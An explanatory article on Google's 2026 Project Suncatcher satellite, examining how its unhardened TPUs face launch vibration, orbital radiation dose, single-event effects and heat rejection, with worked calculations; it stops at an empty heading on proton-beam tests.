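# Testing Google's TPUs in orbit: launch stress, radiation and heat on the 2026 Suncatcher satellite

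## The satellite, its chips and the hazards they face

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project on running AI aboard solar-powered satellites. Its first satellite launched on 1 October 2026. Google built it with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from space. It carries four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that Google designs for machine learning and uses in its own data centers. The chips are not specially designed to withstand radiation, and on the ground, moving air or water cools them. The flight tests whether they survive launch and then compute correctly in orbit, where there is more radiation and no air.

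Google is interested in orbit mainly because of electricity. Travis Beals, the senior director at Google who leads the project, writes in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth, with almost no interruption. Engineers have long proposed to collect this energy with satellites and beam it to Earth, but transmitting it has been the main obstacle. In the project's founding paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues propose to put the computers in orbit and use the power there, so that only data has to cross the atmosphere. Demand on the ground adds to the motive. According to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), Google's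 chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, more than six times the 2022 figure, while public opposition to power-hungry data centers is growing.

### The parts of a TPU

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* defines a TPU as an application-specific integrated circuit, a chip designed for one type of work. A TPU can multiply large tables of numbers and add up the products very fast, though Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* notes that it cannot run a word processor or control a rocket engine. Nearly all the work of a neural network consists of these multiplications and additions. A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce each new piece of text, a computer turns the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer.

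A TPU does its multiplying in a grid of thousands of small units wired directly to their neighbors. Each unit multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes its output to a neighbor. A graphics processor (GPU), the other common type of AI chip, has to read the inputs of every calculation from a register or shared memory and store the intermediate results there. The grid avoids most of those reads and writes. Engineers call it a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses, like blood from the heart. Because the units pass their outputs on, a wrong number in one unit carries through to the finished sum.

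Google tested its sixth-generation TPU, Trillium (v6e in technical documents), in a proton beam to imitate the radiation of space. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, reports that the satellite carries four TPUs but does not name their generation. The beam results apply to the flight only to the extent that the chips in orbit resemble Trillium.

Radiation affects some parts of a TPU more than others. The logic is the circuitry that calculates. In Trillium, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v6e*, it consists of one core with two 256-by-256 multiplying grids and smaller units for other arithmetic and for control. The chip performs up to 918 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The on-chip memory, called SRAM (static random-access memory), is on the same piece of silicon. It is small and very fast, and it holds the numbers that the logic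 is about to use.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies, separate from the processor but in the same package. Trillium has 32 gigabytes of HBM and can read 1,638 gigabytes a second, so it can read all of it in about a fiftieth of a second. The model's weights stay in HBM for as long as the model runs. A bit flip in the chip's logic usually spoils one calculation, but a flip in a weight, if nothing repairs it, introduces the error again every time the chip reads that weight, until someone reloads the model.

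The TPU works alongside a host, an ordinary computer with its own processor and memory. The host streams data into a queue, and the TPU processes the data from that queue. In Google's data centers, one host serves eight Trillium chips. For the proton beam test, Google used a server with an AMD processor as the host. If the host crashes, the whole system stops even if every TPU is intact, so the survival of the TPUs alone does not guarantee that the satellite can do useful work.

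### Hardened and unhardened chips

Spacecraft designers have traditionally chosen radiation-hardened processors, which are designed or manufactured to withstand radiation. Manufacturers can add an insulating layer beneath the transistors so that they collect less stray charge, make the memory cells larger and harder to upset, or build the same circuit three times so that the chip can use the majority result. These measures take up space on the chip, use more power and reduce speed. The market is also small, so a design stays in use for many years. Hardened chips are therefore usually slower than commercial ones and some generations behind them.

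An old processor is often good enough for a spacecraft that mainly has to steer, take measurements and keep in touch with the ground. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want as much computing as possible from each kilogram they launch, and a slow chip does less work for its mass and power. Google would also have to develop a hardened TPU specially and repeat the effort for each new generation, whereas it already uses the ordinary chip and its software every day.

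Commercial parts have flown before. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite the Ingenuity helicopter, which flew on Mars, and NPR mentions the startup Starcloud, which in November 2025 launched a spacecraft with an Nvidia H100, a GPU for data centers. But there was little reason to assume that experience with smaller processors would carry over to AI accelerators, the large chips that do the arithmetic of AI models. Accelerators have large dies, which give particles a bigger target, and are made with the newest manufacturing processes, whose effect on radiation sensitivity is hard to predict. Chips had become less sensitive to radiation as manufacturing advanced, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this trend does not hold beyond the generation the industry labels 5 nanometers. When they published their beam tests in 2025, they knew of no earlier published radiation results for a device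 of this class.

Google accepts that some faults will occur and tries to manage them. Metal shielding blocks some of the radiation, and error checks correct many memory errors. Permanent failures are harder to handle because nobody can replace a dead TPU in orbit, as a technician would in a data center. The simplest remedy Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose is to launch more chips than the job needs. Whether that is affordable depends on how often chips fail, which is one reason to fly a few and monitor them.

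### The prototype and the road to launch

Google announced the project on 4 November 2025. In *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025), it promised two prototype satellites, in partnership with Planet, by early 2027. The satellites were meant to run TPUs and AI models in orbit and to test laser links that could let several satellites share one computation.

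Google then divided those jobs between two launches. One satellite flew in October 2026, ahead of the original date, to test the chips. If the chips hold up, two more satellites will follow in 2027, with more power and with laser links between them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). The change raises the number of prototypes from two to three.

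Planet's contribution includes the satellite bus, the body of a spacecraft that supplies power, steering and radio to whatever it carries. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) reported that, when Google announced the project, Planet planned to use the same bus for the Suncatcher prototypes as for its own Owl mission. The work fitted Planet's existing plan to develop high-performance computing in space.

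The finished satellite is about the size of a refrigerator. It generates up to 1 kilowatt of electricity, roughly what a microwave oven uses, and can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, in short bursts. It uses a version of Gemma, a family of AI models whose weights Google publishes, to answer simple queries. Google eventually has a far larger system in mind. NPR describes clusters of satellites with dozens of TPUs each, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues work through an example with 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of a central one.

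In NPR's report, Beals called the prototype "a very minimal test", a check that the chips can run in space at all. Google hopes to operate it for a year, but the founding paper assumes a working life of five years, so even a perfect mission would leave most of that time untested. A year is long enough to reveal launch damage and record some of the sudden faults that radiation causes. It would reveal less about slow wear, and four chips on one satellite are a small sample for estimating failure rates.

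Beals (2026) announced the launch the same day in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. The satellite flew on Transporter-18, a SpaceX rideshare mission that carried several customers' satellites on one Falcon 9 rocket from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California.

It delivered the satellite to a sun-synchronous orbit in which, according to NPR, the solar panels are almost never in shade. That description fits the dawn–dusk orbit in Google's plans. A satellite in such an orbit passes close to both poles and follows the line on the Earth's surface where day meets night, so the Sun is always off to one side and the Earth hardly ever blocks it. Without the Earth's bulge at the equator, the plane of the orbit would keep a fixed direction among the stars, and the satellite would drift away from the day–night line as the Earth moved around the Sun. The bulge's extra pull slowly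 turns the plane. With the right combination of height and tilt, the plane turns by just under one degree a day, or one full turn a year, which keeps it in step with the Sun.

The satellite needs no heavy batteries because it is in near-constant sunlight. A low orbit is also cheaper to reach than a high one and keeps signal delays shorter, although Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that the dawn–dusk path lengthens the delay to some places on the ground. The height of 650 kilometers they use is for their 81-satellite example, not the prototype. Another drawback is that the orbit passes over the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection from charged particles than it does near the equator.

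### Launch loads, radiation and heat

A week before the launch, Google published *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026). NPR reports that in this post Google said the TPUs will have to withstand the physical stress of the journey, then radiation and extreme temperatures in orbit.

The physical stress comes almost entirely from the rocket. The ride to low orbit takes about ten minutes, and Rojas, drawing on Google's post, describes intense vibration and sustained acceleration of up to 10 g, ten times the pull of gravity. A single component such as a TPU can experience 50 to 100 g. Components can experience more acceleration than the spacecraft as a whole because circuit boards and brackets bend. If the rocket shakes a board at the board's natural frequency, the movement builds up, like that of a swing pushed at the right moments. At 100 g, a part with a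 mass of 100 grams pulls on its mounting as if it weighed 10 kilograms. Such loads, which a server standing in a data center rack doesn't experience, can crack solder joints or work connectors loose.

Radiation hits the chips for as long as they stay in orbit. Behind substantial shielding, most of it is fast protons and galactic cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system. These particles do both gradual and sudden damage, which engineers measure separately.

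Total ionizing dose, the measure of the gradual damage, is the radiation energy a chip has absorbed over its life per unit of mass. The usual unit is the rad, equal to one hundredth of a joule per kilogram, and a thousand rads make a krad. Materials absorb radiation differently, so engineers state which material they mean, which for chips is silicon. As the dose rises, electric charge builds up in the chip's insulating layers. Transistors begin to leak current or switch at the wrong voltage, and eventually the chip stops working. A chip accumulates this dose whether or not it is switched on.

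A single-event effect is a fault that one energetic particle causes immediately. The particle leaves a dense trail of loose charge in the silicon, and if the trail crosses a memory cell, it can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The cell is usually unharmed and works normally after the next write, but the stored number may be badly wrong. Suppose a shop's computer stores a price of 20 dollars in eight bits, as 00010100. Flipping the last bit changes the price to 21 dollars, while flipping the first changes it to 148 dollars. The till will charge 148 dollars because that is as valid a number as 20.

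Silent data corruption is a wrong result that no error check reports. It also happens on Earth, where radiation is only one of its causes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues worry about it most during training, which sets a model's weights by adjusting them repeatedly. An error during training can enter the weights and affect every step that follows. The weights do not change during inference, when a finished model answers a question, so a passing error affects only that answer.

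A particle that strikes a device's control circuits can cause a functional interrupt, in which the device crashes or hangs until it is reset. This wastes time and loses unfinished work, but it is easy to notice, and a satellite can restart a crashed computer automatically. Wrong answers that look right are harder to remedy.

Memory has a well-established defense against flipped bits, the error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The simplest check is a single extra bit that makes the total number of 1s even. One flip makes the total odd, which reveals the error but not its location. An error-correcting code locates the error by applying several such checks to overlapping groups of bits. For example, a group of seven bits can include three check bits. Check A covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check B covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check C covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If bit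 5 flips, A and C fail and B passes. No other single flip produces that pattern, so the memory can turn bit 5 back. A common version for servers adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. It repairs any single flip in that group, and detects any two flips but cannot repair them. Engineers call such a double error uncorrectable, but the system can at least report it and stop.

ECC protects only data already in storage. If a particle disturbs the multiplying grid of a TPU, the chip produces a wrong sum and then computes check bits for it, so every later check passes. A TPU could therefore have excellent protection in its HBM and still give corrupted answers.

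A running chip turns practically all the electricity it draws into heat. On the ground, air or water carries that heat away, but a satellite in a vacuum can lose it only by radiating infrared light. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that more power for computing means more heat inside the satellite's confined space. Google's design uses heat pipes to carry the heat to radiator panels, which release it into space. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, and it needs no pump that could break down. A hotter radiator would give off far more heat, but the chip can get only so hot, so the practical way to get rid of more heat is a larger radiator. That adds weight, and the radiators are already among the prototype's heaviest components. Running a chip in bursts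 also strains the solder joints already shaken during launch, because the materials around the chip expand and shrink by different amounts as it warms and cools.

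## Calculated radiation dose in orbit

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a TPU in a sun-synchronous low orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum. Over the five years they plan for, the total is about 750 rad, which they took as the minimum dose the chip must survive. Both figures come from computer models, not measurements. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), van Berkel writes that Google observed 150 rad a year when it put the TPU in a proton beam, but the operators of a beam set the dose themselves, so a beam test can't measure the radiation in orbit.

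### Where the radiation comes from

The Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons in ring-shaped zones around the planet called the Van Allen belts. The inner belt lies mostly well above a low orbit. But the magnetic field is slightly off-center, so on one side of the Earth the inner belt dips to within a few hundred kilometers of the ground. Engineers call this region the South Atlantic Anomaly, and a satellite in a near-polar orbit passes through it often.

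Gerster and Dickhut (2026), in *Experiment Development and Verification for the Demonstration of Advanced Radiation Shielding*, modeled a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 to 600 kilometers for a satellite that will test shielding materials. Trapped particles dominate the radiation in this orbit, with protons reaching energies of about 400 million electronvolts (MeV) and electrons about 7 MeV. The proton flux, the number crossing a given area each second, rises by several orders of magnitude inside the South Atlantic Anomaly.

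Galactic cosmic rays have far higher energies, but there are few of them, and Gerster and Dickhut attribute only a minor part of the dose to them. Earth's magnetic field deflects most of them except near the poles, where the satellite spends little time. Solar storms release bursts of protons, which also get in mainly near the poles. Exposure to both therefore depends strongly on the orbit. Suparta and Zulkeple (2015), in *An Assessment of the Space Radiation Environment*, investigated whether radiation had caused the loss of contact with a Malaysian satellite that flew close to the equator. Their models predicted a peak cosmic-ray flux 16 times as high for a satellite in polar orbit, and solar particles only for the polar satellite.

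Metal stops some of these particles much better than others. *Radiation Effects and COTS Parts in SmallSats* (Sinclair and Dyer, 2013), a guide to using commercial parts in small satellites, lists how far particles travel before they stop. Converted to thicknesses of aluminum, the distances are about 2 millimeters for a 1 MeV electron and 22 millimeters for a 10 MeV electron. They are about half a millimeter for a 10 MeV proton and 37 millimeters for a 100 MeV proton. A 10-millimeter aluminum shield therefore stops nearly all the trapped electrons and the slower protons, but fast protons and cosmic rays pass through. Stopping electrons produces some X-rays, which penetrate further but add little to the dose.

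### From an orbit to a dose

Google's paper cites a guide by Sinclair and Dyer for its "industry-standard" analysis tools. In the guide, they use SPENVIS, a free online service of the European Space Agency, to calculate the radiation dose over five years in an 800-kilometer dawn–dusk orbit much like Suncatcher's.

The software first traces the satellite's path through the magnetic field. It then uses standard models to look up the flux of particles at each point and energy. AP-8 covers trapped protons and AE-8 trapped electrons. Solar protons arrive in unpredictable bursts, so users of the model for them, ESP-PSYCHIC, must choose a confidence level. Sinclair and Dyer chose 80 percent, meaning an 80 percent chance that the real exposure is lower than the estimate. They warn that 95 percent, though reassuring, can lead engineers to add protection they don't need.

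Adding up the particles along the path gives the total at each energy that reaches the outside of the satellite. Another program, SHIELDOSE-2, calculates how much energy these particles would deposit in a speck of silicon at the center of an aluminum sphere. Repeating this for spheres of different thickness produces a dose–depth curve.

The last step is to divide up the directions from which particles can arrive, because real electronics are not shielded equally on all sides. Sinclair and Dyer's example is a star tracker, a camera that works out which way a satellite is pointing. Just over half of the directions lead through a side wall only 2.5 millimeters thick. The rest lead through the lens, equivalent to 20 millimeters, or the body of the satellite, equivalent to 10. The five-year dose comes to 10.4 krad, of which 9.3 krad enters through the thin wall. Averaging the thicknesses first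 would greatly underestimate the dose, because the average is about 8 millimeters and a uniform shell of that thickness would admit only about 3 krad. A TPU behind a heavy plate with a thin panel on one side would have the same problem.

The method also treats radiation as equally strong from every side. Gerster and Dickhut point out that trapped particles follow the magnetic field lines, so the satellite's forward-facing side receives more of them. They plan to mount their experiment on that side for this reason.

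The particle models are probably a larger source of error. AP-8 dates from 1976. Its successor, AP9, and the matching electron model, AE9, draw on more than 30 satellite data sets from 1976 to 2011, according to *In-orbit background for X-ray detectors* (2022). The newer models have not removed the uncertainty. For heights of 500 to 600 kilometers, *A Comparison of Trapped Particle Models in Low Earth Orbit* (2021) describes the fluxes from AP-8 and AP9 as "dramatically different". *Simulations of expected signal and background of gamma-ray sources* (2021) reports that the newer models give much higher fluxes at low energies and in orbits near the equator. Those differences matter little for a shielded chip in a near-polar orbit.

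*Trapped proton fluxes at low Earth orbits measured by the PAMELA experiment* (2014) compares measurements from a detector in orbit with a version of the AP-8 model, which overestimated the proton flux by about a factor of ten almost everywhere. The detector's systematic error was 10 to 20 percent. Because the comparison is by direction and energy, it does not translate directly into a tenfold error in dose. But behind 10 millimeters of aluminum, most of the dose comes from protons, so an error in the proton flux changes the calculated dose almost in proportion. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not name the particle model they used to calculate their 150 rad or give a range for the figure. It is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and if they used AP-8, the true dose may well be lower.

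### Shielding, altitude and the solar cycle

Sinclair and Dyer's star tracker also shows how quickly the dose changes with shielding thickness. Dividing the dose from each group of directions by that group's share of the sphere gives the dose behind a complete shell in their 800-kilometer orbit.

| Aluminum shell | Dose in five years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm | 17.6 krad | 3,500 rad |
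| 10 mm | 2.6 krad | 510 rad |
| 20 mm | 1.8 krad | 350 rad |

Thinning the shell from 10 to 2.5 millimeters raises the dose almost sevenfold, while thickening it to 20 cuts the dose by less than a third. Below about 4 millimeters, most of the dose comes from electrons, which a little more metal stops. Above that, most comes from protons, which can penetrate thicker metal, and Sinclair and Dyer see little benefit in going beyond about 5 millimeters. The thickness at which this shift occurs varies between missions. *YBCO-based non-volatile ReRAM tested in Low Earth Orbit* (2020) reports a simulated dose of about 200 rad over the whole flight for an experimental memory chip behind about 9 millimeters of aluminum, with electrons and protons contributing similar amounts.

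Sinclair and Dyer's dose estimate is more than three times Google's for the same 10 millimeters of shielding. Altitude probably explains part of the gap, since a higher satellite passes through a denser part of the inner radiation belt. Google's example cluster flies at 650 kilometers, though Google does not state that its dose estimate is for that altitude. Sinclair and Dyer also combined the worst years for protons with the worst years for electrons, which do not coincide.

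Řípa, Münz and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term performance of SiPMs in space environment*, tracked light sensors on three small satellites that started out at 535 to 580 kilometers, one of them for more than four years. Radiation damage made the sensors noisier, but the noise leveled off as the satellites sank, which they attribute to the lower proton flux at lower altitudes. The sensors are only a rough guide to a TPU's dose because protons also damage them by knocking atoms out of place in the silicon, which total ionizing dose does not include.

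Over the solar cycle of about 11 years, trapped electrons are most numerous when the Sun is most active, and trapped protons when it is quiet. An active Sun reduces the number of protons by heating the upper atmosphere, which expands and absorbs more of them at the bottom of the belt. Solar storms aside, a well-shielded chip therefore receives a higher dose in quiet years, because its dose comes mainly from protons. Solar activity last peaked around 2024, so a satellite launched in late 2026 for five years would spend much of its life near the next minimum.

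Google's estimate of 150 rad a year may not apply to the prototype, because Rojas, writing four weeks after the launch, describes its orbit as sun-synchronous but doesn't give its altitude or the thickness of its shielding. With 10 millimeters of aluminum and Google's other assumptions, the TPUs would absorb 150 rad in their planned year. With only 2.5 millimeters, they would absorb about 1,000 rad if the sevenfold ratio between the two thicknesses held in this orbit, which is more than the 750 rad calculated for Google's full five-year mission. At 800 kilometers, the yearly dose behind the same 2.5 millimeters would be about 3,500 rad, above the 2,000 rad at which Trillium's HBM first showed irregularities in the proton beam.

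Sinclair and Dyer write that most commercial components tolerate 5 krad but some fail before 1 krad, and that the weak ones can be identified only by testing. Even most of those should survive 750 rad. On Google's assumptions, components behind 2.5 millimeters of shielding would receive about 5 krad in five years. The radiation tolerance of the power converters and the host's other parts would then matter as much as that of the TPUs.

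A dosimeter beside the chips would measure the actual dose on any one satellite. Gerster and Dickhut use sensors 5 millimeters across, each built around a transistor that radiation damages in the same way as it damages ordinary electronics. Each sensor emits a signal whose frequency falls as the dose builds up, and a calibration on the ground converts the fall into rad.

### Dose and single-event effects

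Radiation dose measures the total energy deposited in a chip, regardless of how that energy is distributed. A thousand electrons can deposit as much energy as one heavy nucleus, but the nucleus concentrates it along a single track. Engineers describe the density of a track by its linear energy transfer, the energy a particle deposits per unit of distance. According to Sinclair and Dyer, only protons and heavier nuclei deposit enough energy in one place to cause single-event effects. Even a fast proton usually causes them indirectly, by hitting a nucleus in the chip and scattering fragments that leave denser tracks.

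A satellite in an orbit with a lower dose can therefore have more errors. Suparta and Zulkeple calculated the radiation dose over three years behind 5 millimeters of aluminum for a polar satellite and for a Brazilian satellite that stays closer to the equator. The polar satellite would receive 24.2 krad and the Brazilian one 1.8 krad, yet the predicted rate of bit flips was about 50 percent higher on the Brazilian satellite, which crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly more often. They assumed magnetic storms throughout, and their polar dose is far above Sinclair and Dyer's, so the comparison between the satellites is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The aluminum reduced the polar satellite's predicted bit flips by only 19 percent.

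NASA (2024) gave small-satellite builders a similar example of a part that survived a year in low orbit, absorbing 2 krad while a memory recorded 500 single-event effects. In a polar orbit, the dose would triple, but single-event effects would increase about tenfold.

To predict error rates, engineers need the flux of particles behind the shielding and the chip's cross-section, a measure of how likely a passing particle is to cause an error. They measure the cross-section in a particle beam. For one small processor, Sinclair and Dyer measured 3.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimeters per bit with 105 MeV protons. About 100 protons per square centimeter would strike the processor each second, so each bit would flip once in 3 × 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 10,000 years. The processor has 67,584 bits of memory, so one of them would flip every 52 days.

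This multiplication assumes that protons of every energy are equally likely to cause an error. NASA supports a more detailed tool, CREME96, which simulates the particles behind the shielding and combines them with the device's measured cross-sections. The result still applies only to the device tested. Li, Zhang and colleagues note in *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) that sensitivity also depends on a chip's geometry, manufacturing process and operating voltage.

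Agüera y Arcas and colleagues counted errors per rad in their proton beam and multiplied by 150 rad per year to estimate errors per year in orbit. This is a reasonable approximation behind thick shielding, where most of the dose comes from protons. Any dose from electrons would make the estimate too high, because electrons add rads without causing errors. Heavy cosmic rays bias it low, because they add almost nothing to the dose but are the particles most likely to upset a circuit. Any error in the 150 rad figure, whether from the particle model or a different altitude, also changes the predicted number of errors in proportion.

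## Vibration tests and the loads of launch

Most of the mechanical stress comes during the ten-minute ride to orbit. Google puts the loads at up to 10 g on the spacecraft and 50 to 100 g on individual components. SpaceX's *Rideshare Payload User's Guide* (2022) lists the loads that satellites sharing a Falcon 9 must withstand. SpaceX revises the guide, so the levels for Suncatcher's 2026 flight may have differed somewhat.

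### The ride to orbit

The engines push the rocket with a fairly constant force, but the rocket gets lighter as it burns propellant, so its acceleration increases until the engines throttle down or shut off. For design purposes, SpaceX combines this steady acceleration with vibration into a single load. In its guide's example, a 260-kilogram satellite must withstand 11 g across its mounting axis together with 2.5 g along it. Google's figure of 10 g is close to this. Rojas describes it as sustained acceleration, but it probably includes vibration too. SpaceX warns customers not to apply these loads to components inside the satellite, because they describe only the motion of its center of gravity.

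Random vibration is irregular shaking at many frequencies at once, like that of a truck on a gravel road. Its main source is usually engine noise at liftoff, according to NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021). Turbulent air adds to it as the rocket passes the speed of sound. For satellites on shared flights, SpaceX specifies 5.57 g rms between 20 and 2,000 hertz, a level high enough to cover an estimated 95 percent of cases. Rms stands for root mean square, a type of average that counts movement in both directions.

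The noise also acts on the satellite directly. SpaceX gives a level of 139.3 decibels inside the fairing, the nose cone that encloses the satellites. That is a pressure of about 185 pascals, which would push and pull on a one-square-meter panel with a force equal to the weight of 19 kilograms. The noise affects solar panels most because they are large and light. A chip deep inside the satellite is shaken mainly by the vibration that reaches it through the structure.

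Shocks occur when the fairing opens and when the rocket releases its satellites. Each lasts milliseconds, and SpaceX describes its severity by the peak acceleration it would cause in a simple part with a given natural frequency. The peak is 30 g at 100 hertz and 1,000 g at 1,000 hertz, and interpolating gives roughly 85 g at 200 hertz. These values apply where the satellite attaches to the rocket, and a shock weakens as it crosses the joints between there and the chips.

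### Why a component shakes harder than the satellite

Engineers use a number called Q to describe how strongly a circuit board resonates at its natural frequency. If a board held at its edges has a Q of 20 and its mounting shakes at exactly that frequency, the middle of the board accelerates about 20 times as hard as the mounting. Random vibration covers a wide range of frequencies, so it nearly always includes the board's natural frequency.

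Miles' equation, which dates from 1954, estimates the result:

g_rms = √(π/2 · f · Q · PSD)

Here g_rms is the rms acceleration of the part, in g, and f is its natural frequency in hertz. PSD, the power spectral density, is the strength of the vibration around that frequency, in g² per hertz.

Suppose a board has a natural frequency of 200 hertz and a Q of 20, and the PSD at its mounting is 0.04 g² per hertz. At resonance, the board multiplies acceleration by 20. PSD is proportional to acceleration squared, so it rises by a factor of 400, to 16 g² per hertz. This happens only in a narrow band, with an effective width of π/2 times the natural frequency divided by Q, or about 16 hertz. Multiplying 16 g² per hertz by that width gives about 250 g², and the square root gives the board's acceleration, about 16 g rms.

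Acceleration in random vibration follows a bell curve, with peaks above the rms value, so engineers usually design for three times rms, the "three-sigma" level, about 48 g here. The acceleration exceeds that level only about 0.3 percent of the time, but a board vibrating at 200 hertz completes 12,000 cycles in a minute and would still exceed it more than a hundred times.

The PSD of 0.04 comes from NASA's *Payload Vibroacoustic Test Criteria* (2026), which prescribes it between 80 and 500 hertz as a minimum test for components lighter than 50 kilograms. The full test spectrum adds up to 6.8 g rms. The test is meant to expose poor assembly, and at 200 hertz it is harsher than the vibration SpaceX predicts in flight. The table applies Miles' equation, with a Q of 20, to both the test level and SpaceX's prediction.

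| Vibration at the mounting | Natural frequency | PSD (g²/Hz) | Response, rms | Three-sigma peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA component test | 200 Hz | 0.04 | 16 g | 48 g |
| SpaceX flight level | 200 Hz | 0.015 | 10 g | 29 g |
| SpaceX flight level | 850 Hz | 0.03 | 28 g | 85 g |

Google's 50 to 100 g is therefore plausible for parts that resonate at several hundred hertz. The table is only a rough guide, because Miles' equation assumes a single natural frequency and a flat PSD around it. SpaceX's figures also apply at the base of the satellite, and the vibration must pass through panels and brackets before it reaches a TPU. If a panel resonates at the same frequency as the board it carries, the panel amplifies the vibration and the board then amplifies it again. If the panel's natural frequency is much lower than the board's, the panel filters out some of the vibration.

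### What can break on a data-center board

Server boards are wide and thin, and their designers assume they will stay in a rack. In *How Google Uses Real-World Vibration Data to Improve Data Center Hardware Testing*, Leung writes that AI has made the components on them smaller, denser and structurally more intricate. The post is part of a Google project on random-vibration tests of off-the-shelf data-center hardware, so the company had some experience testing such equipment for use on Earth.

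The most familiar weak point is the solder. A large chip package typically sits on a grid of solder balls. When the board bends, the stiff package stays nearly flat, which strains the balls between them. Those at the corners stretch most and usually crack first. Within the package, much finer joints connect the processor and the HBM stacks. The stiff package shields these joints from most of the bending. A memory stack also weighs less than a gram, so even at an acceleration of 100 g it pulls on its joints with less force than the weight of a small apple.

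A heat sink is much heavier, so it pulls much harder on its mounting. It can rock against the chip and break the edge of the silicon, or shift so that it no longer touches the whole surface. The chip would still work but would overheat sooner. Heat pipes connect the chips to the radiators. If the two ends of a pipe move differently, the pipe can strain the chip's mounting, or crack and lose its fluid.

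Connectors rely on springy contacts, which vibration can wear or loosen. A brief break in contact during ascent should do no harm, because the satellite is meant to be off. Before and after vibration testing, SpaceX requires customers to check the circuits that detect separation, so that no satellite switches on while still attached to the rocket. The danger is that a plug or memory module will have come out of place by the time the satellite starts up.

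Engineers can protect a board by supporting it at more points or fastening it to a metal frame, which raises its natural frequency. According to Miles' equation, raising the example board's frequency from 200 to 400 hertz increases its three-sigma peak acceleration from 48 g to 67 g. But the board also has less time to move before it reverses, so its peak deflection falls from about 0.3 millimeters to 0.1. This reduces the strain on the solder joints, because bending strains them more than acceleration does. The heat sink, however, pulls harder on its mounting, which needs to be stronger.

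Engineers also glue down heavy components, run adhesive around or under large packages, and lock connectors in place. Damping material lowers Q, and halving Q reduces the acceleration by about 30 percent. Soft mounts can isolate a board from high-frequency vibration, but they let it sway at low frequencies. SpaceX does not accept satellites with any natural frequency below 40 hertz, which limits how soft the mounts can be.

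### The three-axis shake test

The team shook the satellite along all three axes to imitate the frequencies of a rocket launch, according to Rojas, who cites Beals's post. Engineers usually do this by bolting the satellite to a table that a large electromagnet drives back and forth, much as a loudspeaker drives its cone. They shake it along one axis at a time, turning the satellite or the table's drive between runs. All three axes need testing because a board that is stiff along its length may bend easily across its face.

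Rojas does not report how strong the shaking was, how long it lasted, or whether Google first tested the TPU boards on their own. Beals did publish the beam's energy and the doses for the proton-beam test. The accounts of the shake test also don't explain whether or how Google modified the boards. Some changes may have been unrelated to vibration. For example, SpaceX bans pure tin plating, a common finish on commercial components.

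SpaceX's rules give an idea of the minimum test level. A customer can shake the satellite that will fly at 3 decibels above the predicted flight level, for one minute along each axis. Three decibels doubles the PSD, which raises the overall level from 5.57 to about 7.9 g rms. Or the customer can test a sufficiently similar unit at 6 decibels above the flight level for two minutes per axis, then shake the flight satellite at the flight level for one minute. If the 2022 rules still applied, Suncatcher's satellite was shaken at 5.57 g rms or more for at least a minute along each axis.

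Shaking the whole satellite has the advantage that vibration reaches the TPUs through the real panels and brackets, but the vibration may be too weak by the time it reaches a small component. In that case, NASA recommends separate tests, of single boards if necessary. Customers may reduce the vibration level in the whole-satellite test at certain frequencies to avoid overloading the satellite as a whole, but not to protect delicate parts inside it.

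The ride takes ten minutes, but the most violent shaking is brief. NASA sets its standard test durations by assuming that a flight is equivalent to at most 7.5 seconds at the maximum level. A satellite that still works after a minute of testing along each axis has therefore withstood considerably more random vibration than one launch should produce. SpaceX advises customers to test for shock and noise but does not require it, and Rojas mentions neither test.

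Permission to fly is weaker evidence that the TPUs still work, because SpaceX's required tests protect the rocket and the other satellites, and a satellite could pass them with a dead computer on board. To find out whether the electronics survived, engineers have to run them. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center requires a functional test before and after each vibration test, and monitoring during it. Google did not have to follow NASA's standards, and Rojas does not report how the TPUs performed after the shaking. Running the TPUs in orbit is a more direct test of whether they survived the launch.

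Even a functional test can miss damage. A shake test is good at finding loose screws, badly soldered joints and unsecured cables, because these tend to fail quickly. Small cracks are harder to find. A ProFood World report on how Google films circuit boards during shipping tests describes solder joints that crack in transit and then reconnect. While the two sides of the crack touch, current still flows and the board can appear undamaged.

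The test itself can start cracks of this kind in the satellite that will fly. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center notes that, for the same reason, testing flight hardware can't demonstrate how long it will last. Engineers use a separate prototype for that, and shake it for at least four times the exposure they expect the flight hardware to experience. A one-minute test of the flight satellite shows that its joints held for that minute, but doesn't measure how much of their life remains.

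NASA requires vibration tests to come before thermal-vacuum tests. The heating and cooling can then open cracks that the shaking started before launch, when engineers can still repair them. In orbit, the TPU heats and cools with every burst of computing. Over hundreds of cycles, a crack in a joint that was too small to affect the chip on the first day could widen until the joint fails.

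## Proton-beam tests of the Trillium TPU

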